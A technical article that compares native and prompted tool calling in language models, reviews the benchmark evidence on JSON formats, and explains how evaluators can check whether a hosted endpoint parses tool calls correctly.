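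The missing scores are a bigger problem than the bias. A developer who plans to use Llama 3.1 8B through the tool field needs its native score, but the table gives only the prompted one. The ranking also compares Llama's prompted score with Qwen3's native score, so it shows how the models compare when each uses its best available set-up. That comparison is useful to a developer who can choose the mode, but less useful to one whose software accepts only native calls.

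### Small models in 2026

More recent paired runs mostly use small or older models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tests newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but it compares calls written as JSON with calls written as code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of native versus prompt-based calling.

*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on the single-question parts of BFCL version 3. The Qwen3 models reasoned before answering.

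| Model | Non-live, prompted | Non-live, native | Live, prompted | Live, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72.8% | 71.8% | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.7% | 88.6% | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.7% | 88.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 41.9% | 9.5% | 62.5% | 30.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B's apparent 18-point loss from prompting on the non-live questions is probably an arithmetic mistake. The detailed results have no prompted score for one of the four categories. Counting the missing score as zero gives an average of 65.5%, almost exactly the published figure. In the three categories with both scores, the model averages 87.3% prompted and 87.2% native.

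Without that error, none of the Qwen3 averages differ by more than three points. The largest gap, on Qwen3-8B's live questions, comes mostly from the two categories that need several calls at once. These have only 16 and 24 questions but count as much as the larger ones. Sassella and colleagues reported native scores for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so native mode did at least as well overall in their runs. The small advantage for prompting therefore doesn't seem to be a stable property of these models.

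Phi-4 Mini has a much larger gap, but its native scores look suspicious. It scored 0% on the non-live questions that ask a model to choose among several functions, yet 50.3% on the live questions of the same kind. A model that can answer half of the live questions should get at least some of the non-live ones right, so a parser fault or a failed run would explain the zeros better than a lack of ability. Reading a few raw replies would show the cause.

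Taheri and colleagues conclude that models call functions more accurately when they follow ordinary instructions than when they use their native format. Much of their evidence comes from a third condition, a prompt they wrote called IFFC, which tells the model to copy the format of any example values in a function's description. If the example gives a city and a country, the model should write "Paris, France" instead of "Paris". On the simplest non-live questions, Qwen3-4B scored 96.0% with IFFC, 76.1% with BFCL's ordinary prompt and 75.3% with native calls.

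This would mean that the wording of a prompt matters far more than the mode. However, the researchers developed the prompt through repeated tests on BFCL, so it may suit this benchmark better than others. The 20-point gain also appears only in the simple category. In the other three non-live categories, IFFC beat the ordinary prompt by a point or less. The simple category combines questions in Python, Java and JavaScript, and an IFFC run that covered only the Python questions could also have produced a jump of this size. On the simple live questions, Qwen3-4B scored 90.3% with IFFC and 87.9% with the ordinary prompt. This 2.4-point difference seems a more realistic estimate of how much the extra instructions help.

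### Does the training format explain the gap?

The usual argument for native calls is that a model does best with the format it learned in training. Claude's sharp drop in score in MCPVerse supports this, and so do the Qwen3 results with the Oracle toolset. All three Qwen3 models did slightly better with MCPVerse's prompt than with native calls, perhaps because the prompt was already familiar to them. It introduces the schemas with a sentence from Qwen3's own chat template and uses the template's tags for tool results.

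But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Two of the Qwen3 models lost more than 10 points with the Standard toolset, although the wrapping was the same. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 lost nothing with the Oracle toolset, although the prompt was not written to match their formats. Most strong models seem able to handle an unfamiliar format when the prompt is short, but it seems to hurt their scores when they have more to keep track of.

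When prompting scores higher than native calling, the more likely causes are limits of the native interface, errors in the arguments and differences in the instructions. The training format can't explain those results either.

### Missing parallel calls and wrong argument types

Some recent results still come from native interfaces that can't return several calls at once. Taheri and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini, run natively, scored 0% in all four BFCL categories that need parallel calls, but 84.5% on non-live questions where it had to choose among several functions. Sassella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b also scored zero on parallel calls, which they attribute to a known problem with its harmony format. Its overall native score on non-live questions was only 33.8%, but two of the four equally weighted categories were zero, so it must have averaged about 68% on the other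 two.

A fault like this could explain much of o1's drop in rank, but we would need a breakdown by category to confirm it. Such a fault should matter less for current models. The eight other hosted models in the comparison by Taheri and colleagues scored between 69% and 94.5% on non-live parallel calls.

The effect of lacking parallel calls also depends on the benchmark. BFCL's parallel questions require all the calls in one reply. In MCPVerse, a model can make the same calls one at a time and still reach the right outcome, so the task would take longer but the score wouldn't necessarily drop.

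Wrong argument types better explain Llama's results. In the thread Aktsvigun opened, BFCL's maintainer added that Llama made far fewer type errors when prompted than in native mode. A model that writes a magnetic field as `"5"` instead of `5` gets no credit, even though it understood the question. Such errors can lower scores on both single and parallel calls, which fits the finding that both small Llama models did better throughout when prompted.

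Qwen3's native and prompted scores on simple questions are close, so this is not a general weakness of native calls. An evaluator could test the explanation for Llama by converting such values to the required type and rescoring the saved replies. If the gap disappeared, argument types would be the cause; otherwise, the parser and the prompt would be the next things to check.

### Instructions and the decision to call a tool

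A paired test rarely changes only the mode. BFCL's two prompts for Llama 3.1 also differed in their instructions, and MCPVerse's prompt includes not only a format but also general advice to try another method if one fails, retry after connection problems and prefer reliable sources. If the native runs did not include this advice, it may have raised the prompted runs' scores with the Oracle toolset and hidden a small drop caused by prompting.

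Instructions can also change how often a model uses its tools. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked models 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, each with five wordings. The tools could answer every question directly, so a model that made a call was right at least 97% of the time. In the prompted condition, the model wrote each call as a line of text.

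One question was about the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the right tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it started counting the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens before making a call, and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the tool's result, it answered correctly under all five.

The researchers ran three of the models in both modes:

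| Model | Prompted: questions with a call | Prompted: difference between wordings | Native: questions with a call | Native: difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 43 points | 100% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 22 points | 100% | 0 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 26 points | 100% | 0 points |

The first column is an average over the five wordings, and the second is the gap between the wordings with the most and the fewest calls. Prompted accuracy was 92% for Qwen3-8B and 94% for the other two. If the models were as accurate after a native call as after a prompted one, always making a call would add three to eight points.

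Llama 3.1 8B's result here is the opposite of its BFCL result, where prompting scored higher. BFCL checks the details of the call, which exposes Llama's errors with argument types, while the molecule test mainly depends on whether the model makes a call at all.

Models also made more calls in prompted mode when the prompt described the tools differently. With the new description, the Llama model made a call on every question and Qwen3-8B did so on 97%. Phi-4, which the researchers tested only in prompted mode, went from 50% to 94%. Most of the apparent disadvantage of prompting in this test therefore came from one particular prompt.

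The wording also affects comparisons between models. Among the six models the researchers tested in prompted mode, four of the 15 pairs reversed on the molecule questions, meaning that each model in the pair led by more than five points under at least one wording. No pair reversed this way when the models reasoned without tools. A comparison of native and prompted calls that uses only one wording could therefore find a large gap or almost none, depending on the wording.

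Native mode was less reliable when the tools supplied only part of an answer. On questions about financial tables, which required looking up and combining values, Mistral Small made native calls on 28% of questions under one wording and 90% under another. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend testing several wordings and reporting each model's call rate alongside its accuracy. In a paired test, those figures would help distinguish a model that writes bad calls in one mode from one that makes fewer calls in that mode.

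## Does the JSON format itself lower accuracy?

Asking for JSON can lower a model's accuracy, mainly when the format prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Many recent models lose little or no accuracy. But most of this evidence comes from maths and logic questions, and the studies that tested tool calls changed other things besides the format.

Comparing native and prompted mode can't settle the question, because the two modes differ in where a call arrives and often also in the notation the model uses. An API in OpenAI's format returns native calls as JSON even when the model, like Gemma 4, writes them in another notation. Claude may be another example. The programmer Ronacher believes, though he is not certain of the details, that Claude writes its calls in XML-like tags, with simple text arguments as plain text and JSON only for nested values, such as a list of edits to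 a file.

Prompted mode has no single notation either. MCPVerse asked for a JSON list, while BFCL asks for Python-style calls. If Ronacher is right, Claude wrote more JSON in MCPVerse's prompted runs than in its native ones. Claude's large loss of accuracy in the prompted runs could therefore come from the notation, the switch to prompted delivery, or both.

### The 2024 dispute

The worry that JSON lowers accuracy goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. It compared four conditions: free text, JSON mode (an API setting that makes the reply valid JSON), written instructions to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. On reasoning tasks, scores fell under format restrictions, and JSON mode usually did worst. The two-step method was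 almost as accurate as free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

One of the worst results, on a task that required joining the last letters of several words, was caused by the order of the JSON fields. In every JSON-mode reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. Putting the "reason" field first in the schema could have avoided this while keeping the JSON format.

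Parsing failures also played a larger part than Tam and colleagues suggest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified a schema. Their own results show parsing failures in 60% of this model's JSON replies on that test, so much of the drop was probably a failure to extract the answer.

*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) is a reply published on the blog of .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software. Kurt found that a JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the words "must use the tool" but did not name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. With better prompts, his structured runs scored slightly higher than his unstructured ones on all three reasoning tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

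Kurt's criticism of the prompt is convincing, but his rerun tested a narrower question than the original study did. On the last-letter task, his runs scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it, and both used a prompt that asked for JSON. The results suggest that the constraint did no harm, but they aren't evidence that JSON is better than prose. The task has only 150 questions, so the four-point gain amounts to six answers.

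His most useful result for evaluators is that the choice of extractor changed the score far more than constrained decoding did in his rerun. On the same saved free-text replies, a strict pattern gave a score of 35%, a second model acting as parser gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%.

### Room to reason

Later work separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on science, maths and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Without constrained decoding, the six open-weight models lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points compared with free text. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained one to three points.

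For the open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss. Letting it think before replying also did so, at least on the reasoning tasks.

JSON was not consistently the worst format. When the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its maths score fell by 59 points, whereas forcing it to write JSON raised the score by two. The model filled the XML fields with placeholder text, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to XML. They warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of a correct answer.

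Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, comes closer to tool calling, because some of the models submitted their answers to hard maths problems through a function. GPT-4o-mini's results on 100 problems varied widely:

| How GPT-4o-mini gave its answer | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| Detailed JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
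| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

In the last condition, the model wrote only the function's arguments, with no working before them. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it called it on only eight problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote its reasoning and the call in the same reply, and scored 57%, compared with 56% in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote text before its call, and scored 88%, compared with 87%. Native calls therefore had almost no effect on these models' accuracy when reasoning came first. The 10% score shows how large the risk noted earlier for forced calls can be, although a maths problem needs more working than most tool choices.

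Fan attributes the drop in accuracy to formatting competing with reasoning when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation, since its replies to the detailed schema were not cut short and a larger token limit did not help. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, an output limit caused most of the apparent drop from using JSON. The detailed schema lowered its score from 88.7% to 52.5% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of its replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0% with the same schema.

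The evidence on stronger models is less settled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON in the main runs. When Fan later repeated a test with the detailed schema, it scored 60% and then 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the hosted service, which may be right, but the drop still makes the claim that strong models are unaffected less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a difference of seven problems out of 133 that could be due to chance.

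Software can also preserve the model's reasoning by delaying the format constraint. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then enforce a structure. Structural tags work the same way for tool calls.

### Natural Language Tools

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, October 2025) makes the boldest case against JSON tool calls. In its method, a model reads the user's message, writes a short thought, and puts YES or NO beside the name of every available tool. A parser runs the tools marked YES, and a separate step writes the reply to the user. Across ten models, tool selection was correct 87.5% of the time with this method and 69.1% with ordinary structured calls.

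The test used two invented scenarios, a music venue's customer service agent with seven tools and a mental health chatbot with eight. Each scenario had 16 user messages, which were run five times with each of two prompt versions. A reply counted as correct only if it selected exactly the expected tools. For example, a complaint about a t-shirt that hadn't arrived required the tool for past purchases and no others.

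The researchers tested three more models with only the new method, because DeepSeek R1 had no built-in tool calling and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models could not return several calls at once. DeepSeek R1 scored 94%, and the gpt-oss models scored 91% and 83%. These results show that the method can extend tool use to such models, but they do not measure its advantage over native calls.

Johnson and colleagues used native tool calling as the baseline for the ten core models. They sent the tool definitions through each host's API and described the tools again in the system prompt. The comparison therefore changed both the delivery method and the notation, and it had no condition in which the model wrote JSON as ordinary text.

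JSON is unlikely to have caused the 18-point gap here, because none of the tools took arguments. The only JSON a model had to write in each call was the function's name and an empty pair of braces. If Ronacher's description is right, Claude Sonnet 4 may have written no JSON in the baseline, yet it still gained nine points from the new method.

The yes-or-no list is a more likely cause than the JSON notation. The list makes the model give an answer for every tool, whereas in an ordinary call the model names only the tools it selects and can omit one it needs. Fourteen of the 32 messages required more than one tool, and Johnson and colleagues found that these failed more often in the baseline. An evaluator could test this by asking for a JSON object with a true or false value for every tool. If that format were as accurate as the plain list, the notation would not be the cause.

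The instructions also differed. The baseline prompt told the model to call functions only for topics that were "clearly mentioned", while the new prompt also accepted topics that were only relevant. This could have made the baseline models more cautious. However, both prompts asked the model to think first and neither asked it to answer the user, so neither reasoning first nor separating tool selection from the reply can explain the gap, although Johnson and colleagues present that separation as a main advantage of their method.

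Serving faults may also have contributed. Kimi K2 had by far the largest gain, from 39.7% to 90.0%. The researchers ran it through the hosting company Together AI, and they report no check for leaked calls. If a host lost every call, a model would still score 19% by passing the six messages that needed no tool. If the host could return only one call per reply, the maximum would be 56%. Kimi K2's 39.7% could reflect both lost calls and wrong choices, or wrong choices alone, and only the raw output could show which.

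The closed models, which the researchers accessed through each model's own provider, gained 10.6 points on average. That seems a safer estimate of what the method adds, although the sample is small. GPT-5's gain of 6.2 points equals two more messages out of 32.

One of the baseline prompts also mistakenly gave the tool for recalling previous conversations the description of the website tool. This error is unlikely to explain the result, because the method's advantage was larger with the original prompts, which did not contain it.

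### Python in place of JSON

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026) comes closer to holding the delivery constant. It compares ordinary native calls with programmatic tool calling, in which a model writes a Python script that calls the tools as functions. The harness gave the model a stub for each tool, a short Python function with the tool's name and arguments. The model sent its script in a native call to a single `execute` tool, so both conditions used the tool field.

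The researchers ran 14 models on 309 single-question items from BFCL version 4. The table shows accuracy for most of them:

| Model | Native JSON calls | Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% |
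| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Mean of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Eleven models did at least as well with Python, and the newest GPT models gained the most. But the other three lost so much that the average fell. Without those three, Python would lead 82.3% to 78.0%.

Those three models wrote the characters `\n` in their scripts where a real line break belonged, so any script longer than one line failed. The researchers treat this as a weakness of older models. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't have this problem. Putting Python inside JSON may be partly responsible, because a line break in a JSON string has to appear as `\n`, and a model that escapes it twice would produce exactly this error. If that is what happened, a script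 in an ordinary code block might have run.

Python also did worse on the non-live questions that need several calls at once, where average accuracy fell from 85.5% to 71.4%. The line-break error explains part of this drop. But on live questions that offer a choice of functions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.0%.

#### Long chains and large batches

In a separate test of 52 chained tasks, each call needed a value from an earlier one. The introduction reports an 18.8-point advantage for Python on chains of 12 or more calls, but that figure is based on very few tasks, since only ten chains had 13 or more calls. Over all chain lengths, six models did better with Python, seven did worse and one tied. With Python, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. Haiku's drop contradicts the paper's statement that every Claude model matched or beat its baseline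 throughout.

The chains were also artificial, because the stubs only returned the arguments they received. One task asked for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. In Python, the model worked out the circumference itself and passed it to the second function. If the first tool had looked up a customer's balance, the model couldn't have worked out the result itself, and its script would have had to read the tool's real output. The 18.8-point gap is weak evidence about chains of real tools.

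Python's clearest advantage was in very large batches of independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 issued complete batches of up to 70 native calls, but only 75% of its batches were complete at 72 calls, and none were at 100. With Python, it completed every batch at both sizes, because a short loop can make any number of calls. GPT-5.6-Sol made 100 native calls without an omission, so this is not a general limit of JSON. Sonnet's sharp drop could also come from a limit on output tokens, since the model must write every native call in full.

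When the researchers added irrelevant tools to bring the total to 128, Python's average accuracy rose by 5.5 points from 72.6%, while that of native calls fell by 2.3 points from 83.6%. Python looked more robust to the added tools, but it was still about three points less accurate than native calls.

### Coding tools have moved away from XML

Some coding assistants, including Cline, used to avoid native calls by describing their tools in the prompt and asking for calls in XML tags. *XML Tags May Be More Reliable Than Native Function Calling* (April 2025), a post from Cline's rival Roo Code, argued for this approach on the grounds that models had seen a great deal of XML in training and could write it without switching to a special output mode. The post also acknowledged that "the data is thin".

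Both products have since moved to native calls. Baumann, in *Cline v3.35*, announced Cline's change in October 2025 and reported better performance, particularly from GPT-5-Codex, and about 15% fewer tokens. Cline switched one provider at a time, adding native calls for Ollama in January 2026 (Cline, 2026). By December 18, 2025, Roo Code had made native calls the default for every model that supports them but kept XML as a setting (Roo Code, 2025). A third assistant, Kilo Code, added native calls as an experiment, hoping to reduce XML failures such as prose mixed into the markup, missing fields and invented tags (Kilo Code, *native function calling*).

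Roo Code later removed XML calls entirely, and some users objected. One commented on the announcement that the Amazon Bedrock servers they relied on had problems with native calls, so they were staying on an older version.

This change is evidence for native delivery more than for JSON. The companies explained their reasons and reported token savings but gave no paired accuracy scores, and a Claude model that stopped writing a coding tool's XML may have gone back to its own XML-like tags. Models can still fall back on the old format. In version 3.33.1, Roo Code stopped parsing XML in native mode, so an XML call there will not run.

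## How can an evaluator check that an endpoint's tool calls work?

An evaluator can find most of these faults before a benchmark starts by sending test requests to the endpoint and comparing each reply with what the model wrote. For the simplest check, which takes about a minute, Wilson recommends sending the endpoint one question and one tool, without any agent software, to see whether the call arrives in the tool field or in the text. He advises repeating this after every model or server upgrade.

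A single test request will usually reveal that a server has no parser for the model's format, but it can easily miss a fault that affects only some calls. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B scored zero on AGIBenchmark even though its server parsed the calls in 73% of the model's replies. A fuller check needs a fixed configuration, several kinds of request, and a record detailed enough to explain each failure.

### Fixing the configuration

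Test results apply only to the configuration that produced them. An evaluator who runs the server should record the version of the model's files, the serving software, the tool and reasoning parsers, the chat template and the sampling settings. The model's name is not enough, because a template can change while the name stays the same. Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's template this way, so vLLM identifies the corrected copies by commit (a saved version of the files).

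The evaluator has less control with a hosted API. The model's name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of `deepseek-chat`, a name that DeepSeek has kept since May 2024 while upgrading the model behind it several times. All nine developers in the study also offered dated or numbered versions, which are better for evaluations.

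For open models, the evaluator also has to keep the host fixed. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosting companies, and it re-ranks those companies about every five minutes for requests that include tools (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). A benchmark run with the default settings could therefore mix results from several hosts with different parsers. According to OpenRouter's documentation for this feature, also titled *Auto Exacto*, each of OpenRouter's own benchmark runs uses a single named host. Other evaluators can do the same by naming a host in the request.

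The choice of host can greatly affect how often tool calls fail. When OpenRouter stopped ranking GLM-5's hosts mainly by price in March 2026, the share of tool-calling replies with an invalid call fell from about 8% to about 1%. Hosts differ most just after a model's release, so a test from launch week is worth repeating a month later. Oliva blames parsers more often than quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Oliva does not count the causes, but the faults in vLLM and Dynamo fit this explanation, and a parser is easier to check than a model's weights.

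### Choosing the test requests

The probes below use the weather function and an invented function that looks up a customer's order.

| Probe | Example | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a call | "What is the weather in Tokyo?" | One call in the tool field | A missing or wrong parser |
| Needs no call | "What does 'drizzle' mean?" | An answer in text | A model that calls tools too readily |
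| Forbids a call | The Tokyo question, with `tool_choice` set to `none` | Text and an empty tool field | A server that ignores the setting |
| Forces a call | The Tokyo question, with the weather function named in `tool_choice` | One call in the tool field | A constraint that doesn't match the parser |
| Needs parallel calls | "Compare the weather in Tokyo and Kyoto." | Two calls in one reply | An interface that returns only one call |
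| Needs a second call after a result | "What is the weather where order 4417 is going?" | An order lookup, then a weather call | A template that mishandles earlier calls |
| Has marker-like text in an argument | A search for the model's own closing marker | The complete text in the argument | A parser that cuts the argument short |

The evaluator should write many versions of each probe and use the benchmark's settings for reasoning and streaming. The conversations should also be about as long as the benchmark's. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap*, a hosting company's account of preparing Kimi K2.5 for customers, reports that most tool-calling failures appear only after several rounds of reasoning and tool use.

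In one of Fireworks' faults, some client software sent earlier messages back with an empty value in the reasoning field. The chat template printed that value into the prompt as a word, which made calls less reliable in later turns. Newly written probes would probably have missed this fault, but replaying a few conversations saved from the harness could reveal it.

### Recording and classifying failures

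For each probe, the evaluator should save the full request and the full response, including the HTTP status (a code for whether the request succeeded), the text, the tool field, any reasoning, the `finish_reason` and, if possible, the raw output. The status alone can be misleading. On Kimi K2.5's launch day, an overloaded Fireworks gateway returned empty replies with a success code, so client software did not retry them. A harness that saved only the text and tool field could have recorded these replies as decisions not to call a tool.

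The open-source program *Vendor Verifier* runs this kind of test on any API that uses OpenAI's format. It saves each request and response in full, so the evaluator can reclassify a failure later without paying for another run.

Classification should come before scoring, because the same empty tool field can have several causes. Comparing the raw output with the API response separates most of them:

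| Raw output | API response | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A well-formed call | The call is in the text, in the reasoning field or missing | Parser or its configuration |
| A well-formed call with a complete argument | The argument is cut short | Parser |
| A malformed call | The call is in the text or missing | Model, though a faulty prompt may have contributed |
| No call, although the task needs one | Ordinary text | Model or prompt |
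| Nothing, because the request timed out or the body was empty | An error or an empty reply | Endpoint |

An evaluator should record every error in a reply, not just the first. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested tool calling in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Its scorer tried to recover the JSON, then checked the tool's name, the required arguments and their values, and stopped at the first error. In 588 of the 658 failures (89%), it stopped at the JSON step. Some of those replies may also have named the wrong tool, so a better parser might not have made them all succeed.

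The choice of denominator can also hide leaks. OpenRouter publishes an error rate for each host, which is the share of replies with a `finish_reason` of `tool_calls` that contain invalid JSON, an unknown tool name or arguments that break the schema. A leaked call usually ends with `stop`, so the rate excludes it. If a host leaked 500 of 1,000 calls and five of the other 500 were invalid, its error rate would be only 1%.

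The proportion of requests that produce any tool call helps to fill this gap. Clark (2025) reports in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter tracks this proportion too, and that it varied between hosts of the same model by much more than standard benchmarks would suggest. A low proportion can help the evaluator choose which hosts to examine, though it does not prove that calls are leaking.

### Capturing the raw output

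On NVIDIA's Dynamo, an evaluator can get the raw output by adding `"logprobs": true` to a request and joining the recorded tokens, as in the New York weather example earlier. NVIDIA recommends joining the tokens' bytes rather than their printed text, because a single character can be split between two tokens.

If the tool field is empty but the reconstructed text contains a complete call to `get_current_weather`, the model produced the call correctly and the parser or its configuration failed to extract it. If the call in the text is missing a bracket, the model made the error.

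NVIDIA asks users who report a fault to include the full request, the full response, the versions of Dynamo and the engine behind it, and the command that started the server. The command matters because it names the parser. With this information, NVIDIA's engineers can usually locate the fault without running the model themselves.

The method works only for requests without streaming, so it can't catch a marker that streaming splits in two. For gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and Gemma 4, it recovers only the answer, not the reasoning, so it would miss a call written inside the reasoning. That was one of Kimi K2.6's main faults on Dynamo 1.2.0. SGLang, one of the engines that Dynamo can use, rejects the method's requests by default because they slow it down, so the operator has to enable them. An evaluator would normally use the method to investigate particular failures, not to run a whole benchmark.

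The evaluator also needs to inspect the input, because raw output can't show whether the prompt was bad. When vLLM left off the end of Kimi K2's prompt, the model wrote no tool call, and its raw output would have looked like a poor decision by the model. vLLM recommends checking the final sequence of token IDs sent to the model, because two prompts can look identical as text but differ in their special tokens.

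### Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier

An evaluator with no access to the server can compare an endpoint's replies with those of a trusted endpoint. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the 4,000-request test that vLLM's engineer used, compares replies from companies that host Kimi K2 with those from Moonshot's own API.

Half of the requests are public. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes each one as a saved conversation with a list of available tools. The endpoint writes only the next reply, and no tools run. In the published example, a user discusses a phone wallpaper and makes cryptic remarks about enlightenment, and the available tools are a search tool and a web page reader. Moonshot's API answered in text, but searching might also have been reasonable.

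The verifier calculates two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of a vendor's tool-calling replies whose calls pass validation against the tool's schema. Trigger similarity measures whether the vendor and Moonshot call tools on the same requests. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two proportions:

- **Precision** is the share of the vendor's tool-calling replies that fall on requests where Moonshot's API also called a tool.
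- **Recall** is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling replies that fall on requests where the vendor also called one.

Suppose Moonshot's API calls a tool on 500 requests, the vendor does so on 480, and 450 requests are in both groups. Precision is 450/480, or 0.938, and recall is 450/500, or 0.900. The F1 score is twice the overlap divided by the two totals added together:

F1 = (2 × 450) / (480 + 500) = 0.918

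Whether 0.918 (91.8%) is good depends on how consistent the reference is. When Moonshot ran its own API several times, the average F1 between runs was 84% for Kimi K2-0905 and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a vendor with 91.8% would match the official API more closely than the API's own runs match each other. With about 1,958 calls per run, 76% means that roughly 470 calls in each run had no match in the other. Because its own runs vary this much, Moonshot accepts vendors above 80% for K2-0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

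These are some of Moonshot's results from November 15, 2025. Moonshot published individual F1 scores only for vendors below the threshold.

| Model | Endpoint | Trigger F1 | Replies with tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot's API | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 73% or more | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 73% or more | 1,893 | 84.6% |
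| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
| K2-0905 | Moonshot's API | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Groq and Chutes have similar F1 scores, but their call counts point to opposite problems. Groq's score implies that it matched about 805 of Moonshot's 1,274 calls, missed 469 and made 237 others. Two runs of Moonshot's API would differ by about 204 calls in each direction, so Groq's extra calls were close to normal variation, but its missing calls were more than twice that number. Lost calls could explain this pattern, but so could a model that called tools too rarely. Chutes matched nearly all of Moonshot's calls but made more than 1,700 others, calling a tool on over 90% of the requests.

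An endpoint that called a tool on every K2 Thinking request would still get an F1 score of about 66%, only seven points below the threshold, so precision and recall are also worth reporting.

These results are more than a year old and concern models that Moonshot has since replaced. They are useful as examples of what can go wrong, but not for choosing a host today.

#### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

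Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores from other hosts. Many came from the wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other companies'. Users could not tell whether the model or the host was at fault.

The new verifier first checks that the endpoint enforces the required settings. An endpoint that fails this check does not go on to the benchmarks, which cover reading text in images, other visual questions, competition maths, tool calling (using the earlier test) and a full coding task. The maths test is there because its long answers can expose memory faults and damage from quantization that shorter tests miss. Moonshot did not publish the coding test because it needs a separate environment for running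 code. The whole evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so most evaluators would probably run only the tool-calling part regularly.

### What agreement can miss

Trigger similarity compares only whether each endpoint made a call. If Moonshot's API requests the weather in Tokyo and a vendor requests the weather in Kyoto, they count as a match. The Kyoto call also passes the schema check, so neither score would show the error. An endpoint can also score well on trigger similarity while making many invalid calls. In vLLM's test of Kimi K2 after the fixes, the F1 was 83.6%, almost the same as the official API's agreement with itself, yet 24% of the tool-calling replies failed validation.

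The reference endpoint can also be wrong, and the comparison will miss any error that both endpoints make, such as answering in text when they should call a tool. Moonshot's API has its own safeguards against invalid calls, so a vendor can serve the model faithfully and still fall short of the reference. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model, warns that comparison with a single reference cannot distinguish legitimate serving choices from substitution.

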